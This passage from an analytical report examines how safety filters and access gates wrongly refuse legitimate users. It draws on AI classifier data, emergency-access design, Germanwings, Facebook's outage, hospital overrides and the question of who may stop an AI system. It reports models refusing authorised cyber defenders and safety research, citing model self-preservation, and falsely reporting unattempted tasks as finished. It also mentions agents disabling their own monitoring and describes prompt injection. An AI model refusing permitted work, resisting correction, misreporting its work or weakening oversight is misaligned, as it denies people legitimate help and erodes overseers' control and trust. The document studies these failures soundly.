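In the next version, a first check that uses little computing power screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which helps decide whether to refuse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran this system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The first check escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. If every escalated exchange had been refused, the refusal rate would have been about a hundred times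 higher. Adding a stronger classifier can therefore spare many legitimate users a refusal without loosening the first check.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries" and describes it as an 87% drop from the original system. The paper defines the figure as the share of all queries refused, including any that deserved refusal. The 87% also compares unlike figures, because the original 0.38% was the increase in refusals over unguarded Claude in a sample of conversations, and that filter covered only chemical weapons.

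Cunningham and colleagues give a closer comparison in the same paper:

| System | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|
| **Previous generation** | 0.073% |
| **Single classifier that reads both sides of the exchange** | 0.038% |
| **Two-stage version** | 0.036% |
| **Final version** | 0.050% |

On these figures, the final version refused about a third less often than the previous generation and slightly more often than the two designs in between. All four rates are low, and an ordinary user of Claude would rarely have been blocked by any of these filters.

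Specialists might be refused often even when the overall refusal rate is low. Suppose a filter refuses 500 of a million queries, or 0.05%, and toxicologists sent 1,000 of the million. If all the refusals were of toxicologists' queries, the filter would block half of what they sent. Nothing published suggests that the real distribution is this uneven, but Cunningham and colleagues report that their low-compute check flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. To find out how often a gate refuses legitimate specialists, a tester has to count their queries separately.

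### Defenders whom the models refused

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured false rejection among student teams at the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, who defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers analysed 2,390 requests that students made to AI models during the contest. The organisers had authorised the defence, so every refusal was a false rejection, whether it was an outright refusal, a deflection such as advice to consult a professional, or a vague answer that avoided usable detail.

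The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 6.6%. The rate also varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses in one's own system, and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but none of those about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others.

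Stating that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students wrote something like "I'm on the blue team", meaning the defenders, and 11.6% of requests without such a statement. The students may have mentioned their role more often when asking for something sensitive, which could explain part of the gap. Campbell and colleagues therefore rewrote refused requests to remove the statement and sent them again. On the same set of tasks, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

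The evidence has some weaknesses. A refused request can get a different answer by chance when it is sent again, so the rewording may not explain the whole fall. Judging from the published rates, only about 6% of the requests contained a statement of authority, which leaves few refusals to compare. All three models also date from 2024. But *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, from October 2026, found the same pattern in law, where claims of legal authority raised the refusal rates of small models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers.

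Models should not simply believe people who say they are authorised, because anyone can claim to be on the blue team, and attackers do. It would be sensible for a model to ignore the claim, but one that becomes more likely to refuse because of it penalises honest users for explaining themselves. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with attempts at deception.

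The students could rephrase a refused request or do the work by hand, but an AI agent defending a network may be unable to do either. Campbell and colleagues warn that such an agent could fail silently, reporting its task complete while leaving the system exposed. These agents are also likely to have instructions saying they are authorised to analyse threats, which, based on these results, might make refusal more likely.

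### Trusted-access schemes

A typed claim is weak evidence because anyone can make one. Anthropic and OpenAI now run trusted-access schemes that let security professionals establish who they are before they send a sensitive request, so the gate doesn't have to rely on the typed claim alone.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began with one level of access and expanded to three on October 6, 2026. It is open only to paying customers. Anthropic asks each organisation to apply once, aims to reply within seven business days, and lets the organisation's administrators assign places to individuals. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that one successful applicant made public, warns that the company will continue to block ransomware development for all users. It also explains how to escalate suspected false positives, so Anthropic expects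 to block some approved users wrongly.

OpenAI also acknowledges that while it calibrates its safeguards, they may affect legitimate developers and security professionals. It offers trusted access for riskier cybersecurity work and invites some research teams to apply for more permissive models.

OpenAI's safeguards can also send a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, which a count of refusals would miss. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), an April blog post about OpenAI's coding tool, explains that when a classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cybersecurity skills. The user saw a notice, and the technical logs recorded which model had answered. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute everything from that account until the user resolved the flags through trusted access or the restriction lifted. A rerouted defender still gets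 an answer to every question, but not from the model they chose. To detect this, a tester would have to check which model replied or how good the answer was.

A measured rate of wrongful blocks can go out of date because a company can tighten a filter without warning. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, collected complaints from security researchers that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had begun blocking tasks it had accepted days earlier. The report is anecdotal, and some of the blocks may have been correct under Anthropic's policy.

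The biometric distinctions help identify what the companies would need to measure. An eligible researcher who has no paid plan, or whose application Anthropic wrongly declines, has failed to enrol. If the system doesn't connect an approved researcher's request with their approval, the failure resembles a sensor that gets no reading. If it makes the connection but still wrongly blocks the request, the failure is in the decision. Each failure needs a different remedy, and a single refusal rate for approved users would miss eligible researchers who were never approved.

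Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish any of these figures, or how many people appeal, how many appeals succeed, or how long a decision takes. The wait matters because harm can happen quickly. Seven business days is a reasonable time to wait to join a programme, but it's too long for a hospital with an intruder already in its network.

### Safety work that models refused

Public figures for biology are even scarcer. No laboratory appears to publish how often its misuse filters block verified biologists. The nearest evidence comes from *BioFirewall* (2026), which tested whether general-purpose models could screen genetic sequences for danger. The test used 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless stand-ins. Some models declined to examine many of them:

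| Model | Harmless sequences refused | Toxin sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 18 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 37 of 100 | 57 of 100 |

Screening is a protective task, so refusing to examine a toxin sequence leaves it unchecked without preventing any harm. The refusals also distort the models' accuracy scores, because *BioFirewall* calculates those scores only from sequences that a model agreed to examine. A model can therefore score well despite refusing many sequences. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were scored on little more than half the set.

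The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would secretly sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The researchers simulated such a company and gave four models tasks such as generating training data to make another model less inclined to preserve itself. They found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with the safety research. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 refused much less often.

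The refusals depended mainly on the purpose of the research. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often turned down work intended to reduce a model's autonomy, sometimes on the grounds that a model's self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances. The overall refusal rate did not depend on whether the model was working on itself or on a different model. These refusals matter for override channels because correcting a system often means retraining it, and the people responsible may need an AI assistant's help.

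Some of the stated reasons were more defensible. The models sometimes objected that an AI should not take part in its own training, or that changes to a model in public use needed proper human approval. A careful employee might raise the same points. If the simulated researcher showed no sign of having that approval, asking to see it would be reasonable, and a tester should score that differently from a flat refusal. The scenarios varied the purpose, the research method, the threat of replacement and the model's independence. They did not systematically vary who was asking or what approval that person had, so the results can't show whether evidence of authority would have changed the models' answers.

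Some refusals were hard to see when the models worked without a user present. Each model had a tool for reporting that it had finished, and Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often used it without attempting the task. A manager who tracked only which jobs were reported finished could have mistaken these refusals for successes. The simulation responded to some refusals with automatic reminders to continue, and after two or three reminders, the models sometimes did the work.

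AISI's staff also had legitimate requests refused in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format text describing the test scenarios, and its stated reason was that the research involved deception. In another case, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use when they were in a test. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher wrote a document explaining why the work was important, and the Opus 4.5 preview refused even with the document. Souly and colleagues call these cases rare and anecdotal, but the people refused were government safety researchers doing their institute's work.

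Later models refused much less often. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a larger set of 297 scenarios, in which Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview almost never refused. The improvement shows that safety training doesn't have to make models refuse safety research frequently. But all the models tested could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, and AISI warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The near-zero refusal rate in the simulation, though encouraging, doesn't establish how often models would refuse researchers at work.

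## Fail-open, fail-closed and emergency access

A gate that loses power, crashes or receives a reply it cannot read fails open if it admits the next request and fails closed if it refuses it. Jing and colleagues' test reviewer failed closed, because the surrounding software blocked any operation for which it could not read the model's decision.

Neither failing open nor failing closed is safe in every case. Many electrically locked fire exits fail open. A magnet holds the door shut only while current flows, so people can still get out during a power cut. A vault fails closed, keeping its bolts in place without power, because otherwise a thief could open it by cutting a cable.

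Some doors have to fail open from one side and fail closed from the other. The street door of an office often has a push bar on the inside that works even if the electronics fail, and a badge reader on the outside that leaves the door locked if it breaks. This works because the people who need to escape and the people who want to break in are on opposite sides. A cockpit door is harder to design because the dangerous person and the person who needs to get through could each be on either side.

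An AI system with a stop control has at least two gates, one that checks the system's actions and one that checks who may stop it, and the same fault could disable both. If the identity verification service goes down and both gates fail closed, operators can't log in to stop the system, but the system can't take new actions either. If the action gate fails open while the stop gate fails closed, the system keeps running and nobody can stop it. Describing an AI system as "failing closed" is therefore incomplete without specifying which gate.

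Choosing how a gate fails also does nothing for a person whom a working gate wrongly refuses. That person needs another way through.

### What emergency access consists of

Emergency access is a prepared, logged way to bypass the normal check when it wrongly refuses someone. Engineers also call it break-glass access, after the glass people break to reach a fire alarm.

Microsoft publishes guidance on emergency accounts for Entra, the service that many organisations use to control who can sign in to their systems. It describes several ways every administrator can be locked out. The phone network that delivers their login codes may fail, or the last person with full powers may leave the company. Lockout can also happen when every system is working, if all the administrators' powers are dormant until someone approves their activation. By default, only an administrator whose powers are already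 active can give that approval, so none of them can regain access.

Microsoft's advice covers five parts of emergency access:

| Part | What Microsoft advises | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Prior authorisation** | Give at least two accounts permanent full powers, and keep a current list of who may use them | Staff need an approval that nobody can give |
| **Separate credentials** | Use a different login method from the everyday accounts, such as a security key kept in a fireproof safe | One fault blocks both the normal and the emergency login |
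| **Logging** | Alert other administrators whenever anyone signs in | An intruder uses the account unnoticed |
| **Review afterwards** | Establish whether each use was a drill, an emergency or misuse | Staff start using the account for convenience |
| **Regular validation** | Sign in and perform an administrative task at least every 90 days | The first person to need the account finds that it doesn't work |

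Validation checks the other four parts. Microsoft tells organisations to repeat it whenever IT staff change, to confirm the alerts fire, and to make sure any device needed for login can connect by two network paths that won't fail together. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that an organisation which skips these tests may discover in a crisis that the credentials have expired or someone has disabled the accounts. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, recommends testing every 30 to 90 days and simulating an outage as well. A simulated outage is a much better test, because a login that works on a normal day may depend on the service whose failure would cause the emergency.

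Microsoft wants emergency accounts exempt from any policy that could block a sign-in, whereas Jisc suggests restricting them, where feasible, to trusted network addresses. Jisc's restriction would block a thief signing in from abroad, but also an administrator working from home because the office network is down. An organisation that adopts the restriction should include that situation in its drills.

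### A cockpit door that kept out the captain

On 24 March 2015, Germanwings flight 9525 was cruising at 38,000 feet over southern France when the captain left the cockpit. Half a minute later, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain could not get back in. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The French air accident investigation agency, the BEA, concluded in its final report, *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), that the co-pilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately.

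After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that could withstand gunfire, grenade fragments and attempts to force them open. Because pilots might collapse behind such a door, the rules also provided for emergency access. On this Airbus A320, cabin crew could enter a normal or an emergency code on a keypad outside the cockpit, and the pilots had a switch inside with UNLOCK and LOCK positions.

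| Code entered outside | Response inside | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | None | A buzzer sounds for one second and the door stays locked |
| **Normal** | UNLOCK | The door unlocks |
| **Emergency** | None for 15 seconds | The buzzer sounds throughout, then the door unlocks for 5 seconds |
| **Emergency** | LOCK within 15 seconds | The door stays locked and the keypad stops working for 5 minutes |

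The emergency code was meant for cases where the pilots could not respond. The LOCK position guarded against a hijacker who had obtained the code. Euronews (2015) reported critics' concern that attackers could pressure cabin crew into revealing it. The keypad could not distinguish a captain from a hijacker who knew the code, so the design left the final decision to whoever was inside the cockpit.

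About four minutes after the captain left, and six and a half minutes before the crash, the cockpit recorder picked up a one-second buzz, which matches the normal code. Four calls on the cabin telephone followed, then knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened, and finally violent blows on the door. The investigators found no other buzz during the descent, but that doesn't show whether anyone tried the emergency code, because a keypad disabled by LOCK would have ignored it. Each use of LOCK disabled the keypad for five minutes, so two uses would have lasted until the crash.

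The lock worked as its designers intended, and a tester who checked it against its specification would have passed it. The mistake was in the specification, which assumed the threat would come from the cabin. BEA found that regulators had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit, even when they later refined the rules. There had been a warning sixteen months earlier, when a Mozambican airliner crashed in Namibia, killing 33 people. The captain was alone in the cockpit, someone had repeatedly set the autopilot to descend to the ground, and the recorder had picked up knocking and calls from outside.

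BEA considered several designs that would always let a captain into the cockpit, including a fingerprint reader for the flight crew. Such a design could admit a captain who is himself the danger, as on a JetBlue flight in March 2012 that BEA lists among earlier incidents. The captain began talking incoherently to his co-pilot and then left the cockpit, and the co-pilot brought in an off-duty captain to help. When the first captain ran back and tried to enter his code, passengers restrained him, and the aircraft landed safely. A fingerprint reader would have recognised him as a captain and could have let him in. Better identification would not have shown which captain to admit, because both were who they claimed to be.

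The rule changes addressed who was in the cockpit and did not alter the lock. Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent measures. When one pilot leaves, a flight attendant comes in and can open the door from the inside. A German government task force reported in November 2015 that the country's airlines had introduced the rule quickly and that it increased safety, although pilot and cabin crew unions suggested it could be abolished. German airlines dropped it in 2017.

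BEA gave the rule qualified support. A second person can unlock the door, and their presence might interrupt a suicidal pilot's train of thought, but pilots have deliberately crashed aircraft with a colleague sitting beside them. The rule also brings another person into the cockpit who could be an attacker. BEA recommended no change to the doors because it considered an attack from the cabin a greater threat than another crash like this one, though it did not estimate how likely either was.

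### Facebook's engineers at their own doors

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 began with a false acceptance, when a bug in an auditing tool let through a command that the tool should have blocked. Someone had issued the command during routine maintenance to check the capacity of the backbone, the private network that links the company's data centres, but it disconnected the whole backbone (Facebook, 2021). Communications of the ACM quoted a security expert who found it alarming that such a tool could be a single point of failure.

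A precaution then made things worse. Facebook's smaller sites run the servers that other computers use to find its services. A site that cannot reach the data centres stops advertising these servers to the internet. This is a sensible way to fail closed when one site has a bad connection and the others can take over. With the backbone gone, every site stopped advertising its servers at once, so they became unreachable even though they were still running.

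The engineers could not connect to the data centres in the normal way, and their out-of-band network, a separate connection for use when the main one fails, was down too. The fault had also broken many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages. According to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021), employees' digital badges stopped working, which locked them out of the company's offices. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres in person, but security designed to stop intruders made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify, even with physical access. It took extra time to start the procedures that would let the engineers in and allow them to work.

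Santosh Janardhan, the company's head of infrastructure, defended the security measures in the same account: "I believe a tradeoff like this is worth it". In his view, much better protection every day justified a slower recovery from an event he hoped would be rare.

He may well be right. Attackers probe a company like Facebook constantly, but it seldom loses its whole network, and most people can tolerate a few hours without social media. But the company did not publish how much time the security added or what attacks it had prevented, so outsiders can't check whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. There were also more options than he implied. An out-of-band network that survived the loss of the backbone would have let engineers start work sooner, without making the buildings any easier to break into. A rehearsed procedure for getting them inside might have done the same.

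Facebook did rehearse other failures, in exercises it called storms, by taking a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It credited the storms with helping engineers bring everything back safely. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden surge could have caused new failures. But Facebook had never run a storm that simulated losing the backbone, so it had never tested whether its engineers could get in without it.

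### Hospitals where the exception became routine

Hospitals have made the opposite choice from Facebook. Røstad argues in *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* that clinicians must be able to bypass access controls in a crisis, because having the information then matters more than privacy. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis on access to Norwegian patient records, summarises Røstad as saying that a hospital should allow access when in doubt, whereas most safety-critical systems deny it.

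Hospitals had difficulty because doubt turned out to be common. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (2006), Røstad and Edsberg examined the access logs of a hospital record system and found that staff used its exceptions so often, and so widely across the hospital, that it made no sense to call them exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study with a similar result. About 45% of users had authorised themselves to open records, and had opened roughly half of 100,000 patients' records that way.

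Hystad reports later figures from Røstad that separate two kinds of override at eight Norwegian hospitals. One was for emergencies. The other was for ordinary work that the access rules did not cover, and staff used it by giving a reason for opening the record. In one month, staff used the emergency override 67 times and the general one 54,096 times.

Those 54,096 uses are a rough measure of false rejection. The normal rules tied access to a person's role and department, but patients move between departments as their diagnoses change, and the rules did not keep up. Some of the uses may have been snooping, and the count does not distinguish these from legitimate work. A log of overrides still gives the owner of a gate a ready-made list of the times people thought the gate was wrong. According to Hystad, Røstad's remedy is to build the predictable exceptions into the normal rules so that the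 override becomes rare again.

Routine use also weakens the safeguards around the override. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, staff used the general override to open about 15% of the documents they viewed. A third of its most frequent users did not deliberately choose the reason they gave for using it. In interviews with 17 heavy users, about half called the override irritating and the other half said you get used to it.

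That is too many entries to review by hand. At two minutes each, 67 uses would take a little over two hours to check, while 54,096 would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly eleven people working full-time for that month. *Elektronisk pasientjournal og taushetsplikt*, by Norway's health regulator, Helsetilsynet, describes the consequence at two large hospital trusts it inspected in 2006, where clinical staff who snooped in patients' records ran little risk of being caught.

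### Always and never

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case of this problem. Their designers follow the "always/never" rule, which requires that a weapon always work when someone with the authority to use it gives the order and never detonate otherwise. A false acceptance could destroy a city, and a false rejection could leave a country unable to retaliate, which might tempt an enemy to strike first.

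In the early 1960s, American officials worried that little except guards and procedures prevented people nearby from using the nuclear weapons that the United States had stationed in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft. President Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons in 1962. The lock, called a permissive action link, is a coded switch built into the weapon. It blocks arming until someone enters the right code, which commanders keep away from the weapon and release with the order to use it. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The link controls only who can arm the weapon, and separate devices are meant to prevent a detonation in a fire or crash.

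The lock reduces the risk of unauthorized firing, but it also makes a legitimate order to fire less certain to succeed. If an attack kills the people who hold the codes or cuts their communications, a crew with such an order may be unable to carry it out. An emergency way to bypass the code would let the crew fire, but it would also bring back the risk of unauthorized firing that the lock was built to prevent.

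Britain relies more on prior authorisation. Its missile submarines can fire without a code from outside, and each carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. This guards against false rejection, but it requires trusting the crew, who have to act together to launch.

The best-known story about nuclear codes comes from Bruce Blair, a launch officer for America's Minuteman missiles in the 1970s. He wrote in 2004 that the air force had set the missiles' unlocking code to eight zeros so that a missing code could never delay a launch. The air force denies ever using such a code. If Blair was right, officers quietly removed the protection against false acceptance because they feared a false rejection. The hospital logs are much better evidence that people work around gates they expect to block them.

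### Attackers can use the emergency route too

Microsoft's emergency accounts have full powers, credentials that don't expire and an exemption from the policies that block other sign-ins, so they would be very useful to an intruder. Every emergency route carries some version of this risk. People who defend emergency access usually argue that logging, delay and two-person rules will contain it.

Logging works best against people who will still be around to face the consequences. In Denmark, patients can see who has opened their records, and the health service writes to them if a doctor who isn't treating them has looked. *Nationwide citizen access to their health data* reports that Danish auditors also check a random sample of the logs twice a year and find a small number of abuses, a few serious enough to lead to a sentence. A sample will still miss most of the cases that patients don't report.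 Software can help check more of the logs. In a Norwegian pilot that Hystad describes, a program analysed about 7.3 million record openings and scored 150 as especially suspicious. Hospital managers followed up 29.

Logging can also keep people from information they should see, which is the error emergency access is supposed to correct. Hystad cites a survey in which 14.7% of respondents agreed, at least slightly, that the thought of the log had stopped them reading confidential information that they ought to have read for their work. The system would have let them in, but they didn't try, so a count of rejected requests would not include them. Operators might likewise avoid using a stop control if they expect to get into trouble for it.

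A delay protects a gate only if someone can use the time to object. The cockpit door's 15-second delay gave an honest pilot time to keep a hijacker out, but it also gave the Germanwings co-pilot time to keep the captain out. If nobody can object, a delay holds up attackers and legitimate users equally. In an override channel with a 30-second deadline, a 15-second delay would also use up half the available time.

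A two-person rule makes it harder for one traitor or one stolen credential to open the gate, but it can also keep legitimate users out when too few authorised people can be reached. Suppose each authorised person is reachable 90% of the time. If the rule requires two named people, both will be reachable only 81% of the time. If any two from a group of five will do, the figure rises to 99.95%, but an attacker then has ten possible pairs to corrupt instead of one. Both figures assume that people become unreachable independently, and a failed phone network could cut off all five at once.

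Limiting what the emergency route can do also helps. In the Norwegian systems that Hystad describes, the emergency override typically opens only part of a patient's record for a limited time, and the clinician has to repeat the request to see more. Stop controls are well suited to such limits, because an emergency credential that can halt an AI system but cannot restart it, change it or read its data is much less useful to a thief than a full administrator account. The thief could still interrupt important work, so a laboratory would have to decide how much harm a wrongful halt could do.

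These measures make emergency access defensible where misuse is traceable, limited or reversible. They work poorly against someone who is willing to die, or who needs to succeed only once to do irreparable damage. This is why the always/never problem has no satisfactory solution and BEA would not recommend making cockpit doors easier to open from outside.

A single convincing case would show that refusing a legitimate principal can do as much harm as admitting an attacker, and Germanwings Flight 9525 comes close. A hijacker who got through the cockpit door and crashed the aircraft into the same mountain would have killed the same 150 people. But letting the captain back in might not have saved them. On an EgyptAir flight in 1999, the captain got back into the cockpit during a dive and asked the relief co-pilot to pull up with him. The co-pilot kept pushing the nose down, and all 217 people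 on board died. Locking out the Germanwings captain removed the best remaining chance of saving the aircraft, but nobody can say how good that chance was.

The cases support a modest form of the premise, but not a general rule that wrongly refusing someone is as bad as wrongly admitting someone. Facebook lost time because of its locked doors. The hospital logs record how often staff felt the need to override a refusal, but not how many patients would have come to harm without the override. For a nuclear weapon, one wrongful admission could be worse than almost any refusal. The owner of a gate has to compare the two errors for that gate, and consider that the person the owner trusts most may be the one who should be stopped.

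## Who may stop an AI system, and how it can tell

A gate that receives a stop command has to establish who sent it (identity), whether that person may give it (authority), and whether obeying would leave the AI system more or less restrained (direction). The Germanwings keypad checked only a code, which establishes neither identity nor authority.

### Identity, authority and direction

Security engineers use authentication to check identity and authorisation to check authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews how AI agents get permission to use other software, and warns that people often conflate authentication with authorisation. An agent can hold a valid credential but lack authority for the specific action it requests.

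The review arranges the parties in five layers: the people whose requests start the work, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it creates, and the tools they use. Authority begins with the people and should never grow as it passes down. An email the agent opens is in the bottom layer, so an instruction inside it has no authority of its own, even if it is presented as coming from the agent's owner. Attackers plant such instructions hoping the agent will act on them with the owner's authority, a technique called prompt injection.

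A person may also hold only some of the powers over an AI system, which include pausing one task, shutting down a whole service, retraining a model and restarting it. Similarly, anyone in a station may press an escalator's stop button, but normally only staff restart it.

Often nobody has settled who may stop an AI system. Perez had two language models independently code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213 of them for analysis. In roughly 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and AI agents. A better login won't help if nobody has the authority to stop a system. These findings are approximate because the models had to judge what could have happened.

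Direction is a separate matter from either identity or authority, as four messages to an AI agent illustrate:

| Message | Identity | Authority | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A logged-in customer asks it to stop that customer's task** | Known | Yes | More restrained |
| **The same customer asks it to stop everyone's tasks** | Known | No | More restrained |
| **An unsigned email from "the security team" asks it to pause** | Unknown | Yes, if genuine | More restrained |
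| **The same email asks it to switch off its monitoring** | Unknown | Depends on company policy | Less restrained |

The wording of a request is a poor guide to whether it adds or removes a restraint on an AI system. "Stop logging" and "pause the safety monitor" sound like stop commands, but obeying them removes a restraint. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

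Corrections are harder to classify than stops. New training might make a model more cautious or strip out its safeguards, and even the person who orders it may not know which it will do. A gate should therefore require better evidence of authority for a correction than for a stop.

### How sure the gate needs to be

A gate can rarely verify with certainty that a request is legitimate, so its owner has to decide how much doubt to accept. Let p be the probability that the request comes from someone entitled to make it. Let A be the loss from a false acceptance and R the loss from a false rejection, with no loss from a correct decision.

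If the gate accepts the request, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)A. If it refuses, the expected cost is pR. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p)A is less than pR, which rearranges to:

p > A / (A + R)

The sender's identity and authority affect p, the probability that a command is real. The harm from a wrong decision depends on whether the command would stop the system or remove a safeguard. If obeying a forged stop command does 1 unit of harm and blocking a real one does 99, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The gate should then obey any stop command with more than a 1% chance of being real, even if it is probably fake. For a request to remove a safeguard, obeying a forgery does 99 units of harm and refusing a real request does 1, so the threshold is 99%.

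These harm values are invented, and a laboratory's estimates could easily be wrong by a large factor. For stop commands, such errors may not matter much. If obeying a forged stop has a harm of 1, the threshold is about 5% when blocking a real stop has a harm of 20, and 0.2% when it has a harm of 500. A gate's decision would change only for requests whose probability of being real falls between those two thresholds.

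The rule also changes what a failed credential check should mean. In a company where 90% of the stop commands that arrive are genuine, the gate might look for a digital signature, a code that only an authorised sender should be able to produce. The signature check succeeds for 98% of genuine commands and for 0.1% of forged ones. A command then arrives and fails the check:

- Before the check, the odds that the command was genuine were 9 to 1.
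- A genuine command fails the check 2% of the time and a forged one 99.9% of the time, so the failure multiplies the odds by about 0.02.
- The new odds are about 0.18 to 1, which is a probability of 15%.

If there is only a 15% chance that the person making a request is authorized, the gate should still obey a stop command, but it should certainly refuse to remove a safeguard. Most login systems instead turn away anyone who fails the check, whatever they want to do, so an operator trying to halt a system has to meet the same standard as one trying to unlock it.

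An AI system making these estimates could use doubt as an excuse to keep working. A 1% threshold limits this problem, because the system would have to be at least 99% sure that an order was forged before ignoring it. But it could still misjudge the probability. The people responsible should therefore decide in advance how serious each kind of mistake would be and, where possible, put the check in software that the AI system does not control. A switch that cuts the system's power works regardless of the system's estimate.

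### When stopping is dangerous

The 1% threshold is based on the assumption that an unnecessary stop does little harm. This is usually true for an agent writing code, but it may be false for a system driving a car at 110 kilometres an hour or adjusting a hospital ventilator. If "stop" means that the car brakes in a motorway lane or the ventilator stops pumping air, a forged command could kill someone.

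Designers can respond by raising the threshold, but they can often do better by changing what the command does. The car could leave the road at the next safe place. The ventilator could return to the last settings a clinician chose and sound an alarm, so that the AI system no longer controls the machine but the patient keeps breathing. The table uses invented costs to show the effect:

| Request | Cost of wrongly obeying | Cost of wrongly refusing | Obey above |
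|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop a coding agent** | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| **Remove a safeguard** | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| **Switch off a ventilator** | 1,000 | 99 | 91% |
| **Return a ventilator to a clinician's settings** | 5 | 99 | 5% |

A nurse whose badge has failed is much more likely to get the AI system to give up control of the ventilator with the safer command.

Perez makes a related distinction between simple stops, like the escalator's, and sequenced shutdowns, like a process plant's. Separate deadlines for accepting the order and completing the halt are even more useful for sequenced shutdowns because they take time. A car might have two seconds to acknowledge the order and begin slowing, and two minutes to reach a safe place.

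Doing nothing is not a reliable fallback for these machines. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets inaction as a model's default when two of its highest-ranking rules conflict. That is sensible for a chatbot, which can decline to answer, but a car keeps moving when it stops steering.

### Forged stops in bulk

An attacker who learns that a gate obeys doubtful stop commands can send it many forged ones. Suppose 1,000 forged commands arrive for every genuine one, and the gate can't tell them apart. Each command then has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being genuine, or about 0.1%. This is below the 1% threshold, so under the rule the gate refuses them all.

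Forged stop commands may help an attacker whether or not the gate obeys them. If the gate obeys, the service goes down. If it ignores stop commands, the operators can no longer stop the system, perhaps just as the attacker does something they would want to stop.

If the system can pause briefly while someone checks the command, that helps a little, because the harm from a forgery might fall from 1 to 0.05. The threshold then falls to about 0.05%, so pausing is worthwhile even at 1,000 forgeries for every real command, but not at 10,000. An attacker who can send 1,000 messages can probably send 10,000. The calculation also counts the harm from each forgery separately, but a steady stream of short pauses can keep a system from doing any work.

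The gate therefore needs evidence that is hard to fake. With the signature check from the earlier example, a signed command sent during the flood has about a 49% chance of being genuine, far above the threshold, while an unsigned command has almost no chance. The gate should obey an unsigned stop command on a quiet day but ignore one during an attack, when an operator whose credential has failed will need the emergency route.

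Limiting what each sender can stop also reduces the damage an impostor can do. If customers can halt only their own agents, someone who steals one customer's password can disrupt only that customer's work. The power to stop the entire service can stay with a few people who have stronger credentials and a separate way to reach the system.

### Two principals who disagree

Suppose an engineer orders an AI system to stop, and a minute later a manager with equal authority orders it to carry on. The system can verify both people, so each request is almost certainly legitimate. The cost rule deals with doubt about whether a request is legitimate, so it doesn't determine which one the system should follow.

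When orders conflict, an AI system could follow the latest one. In its 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells models to treat an instruction as superseded when a later message at the same level of authority contradicts it. This works well when a user changes their mind about the colour of a chart, but badly for stop commands, because a manager who hasn't heard about the danger could cancel an engineer's stop without realising it.

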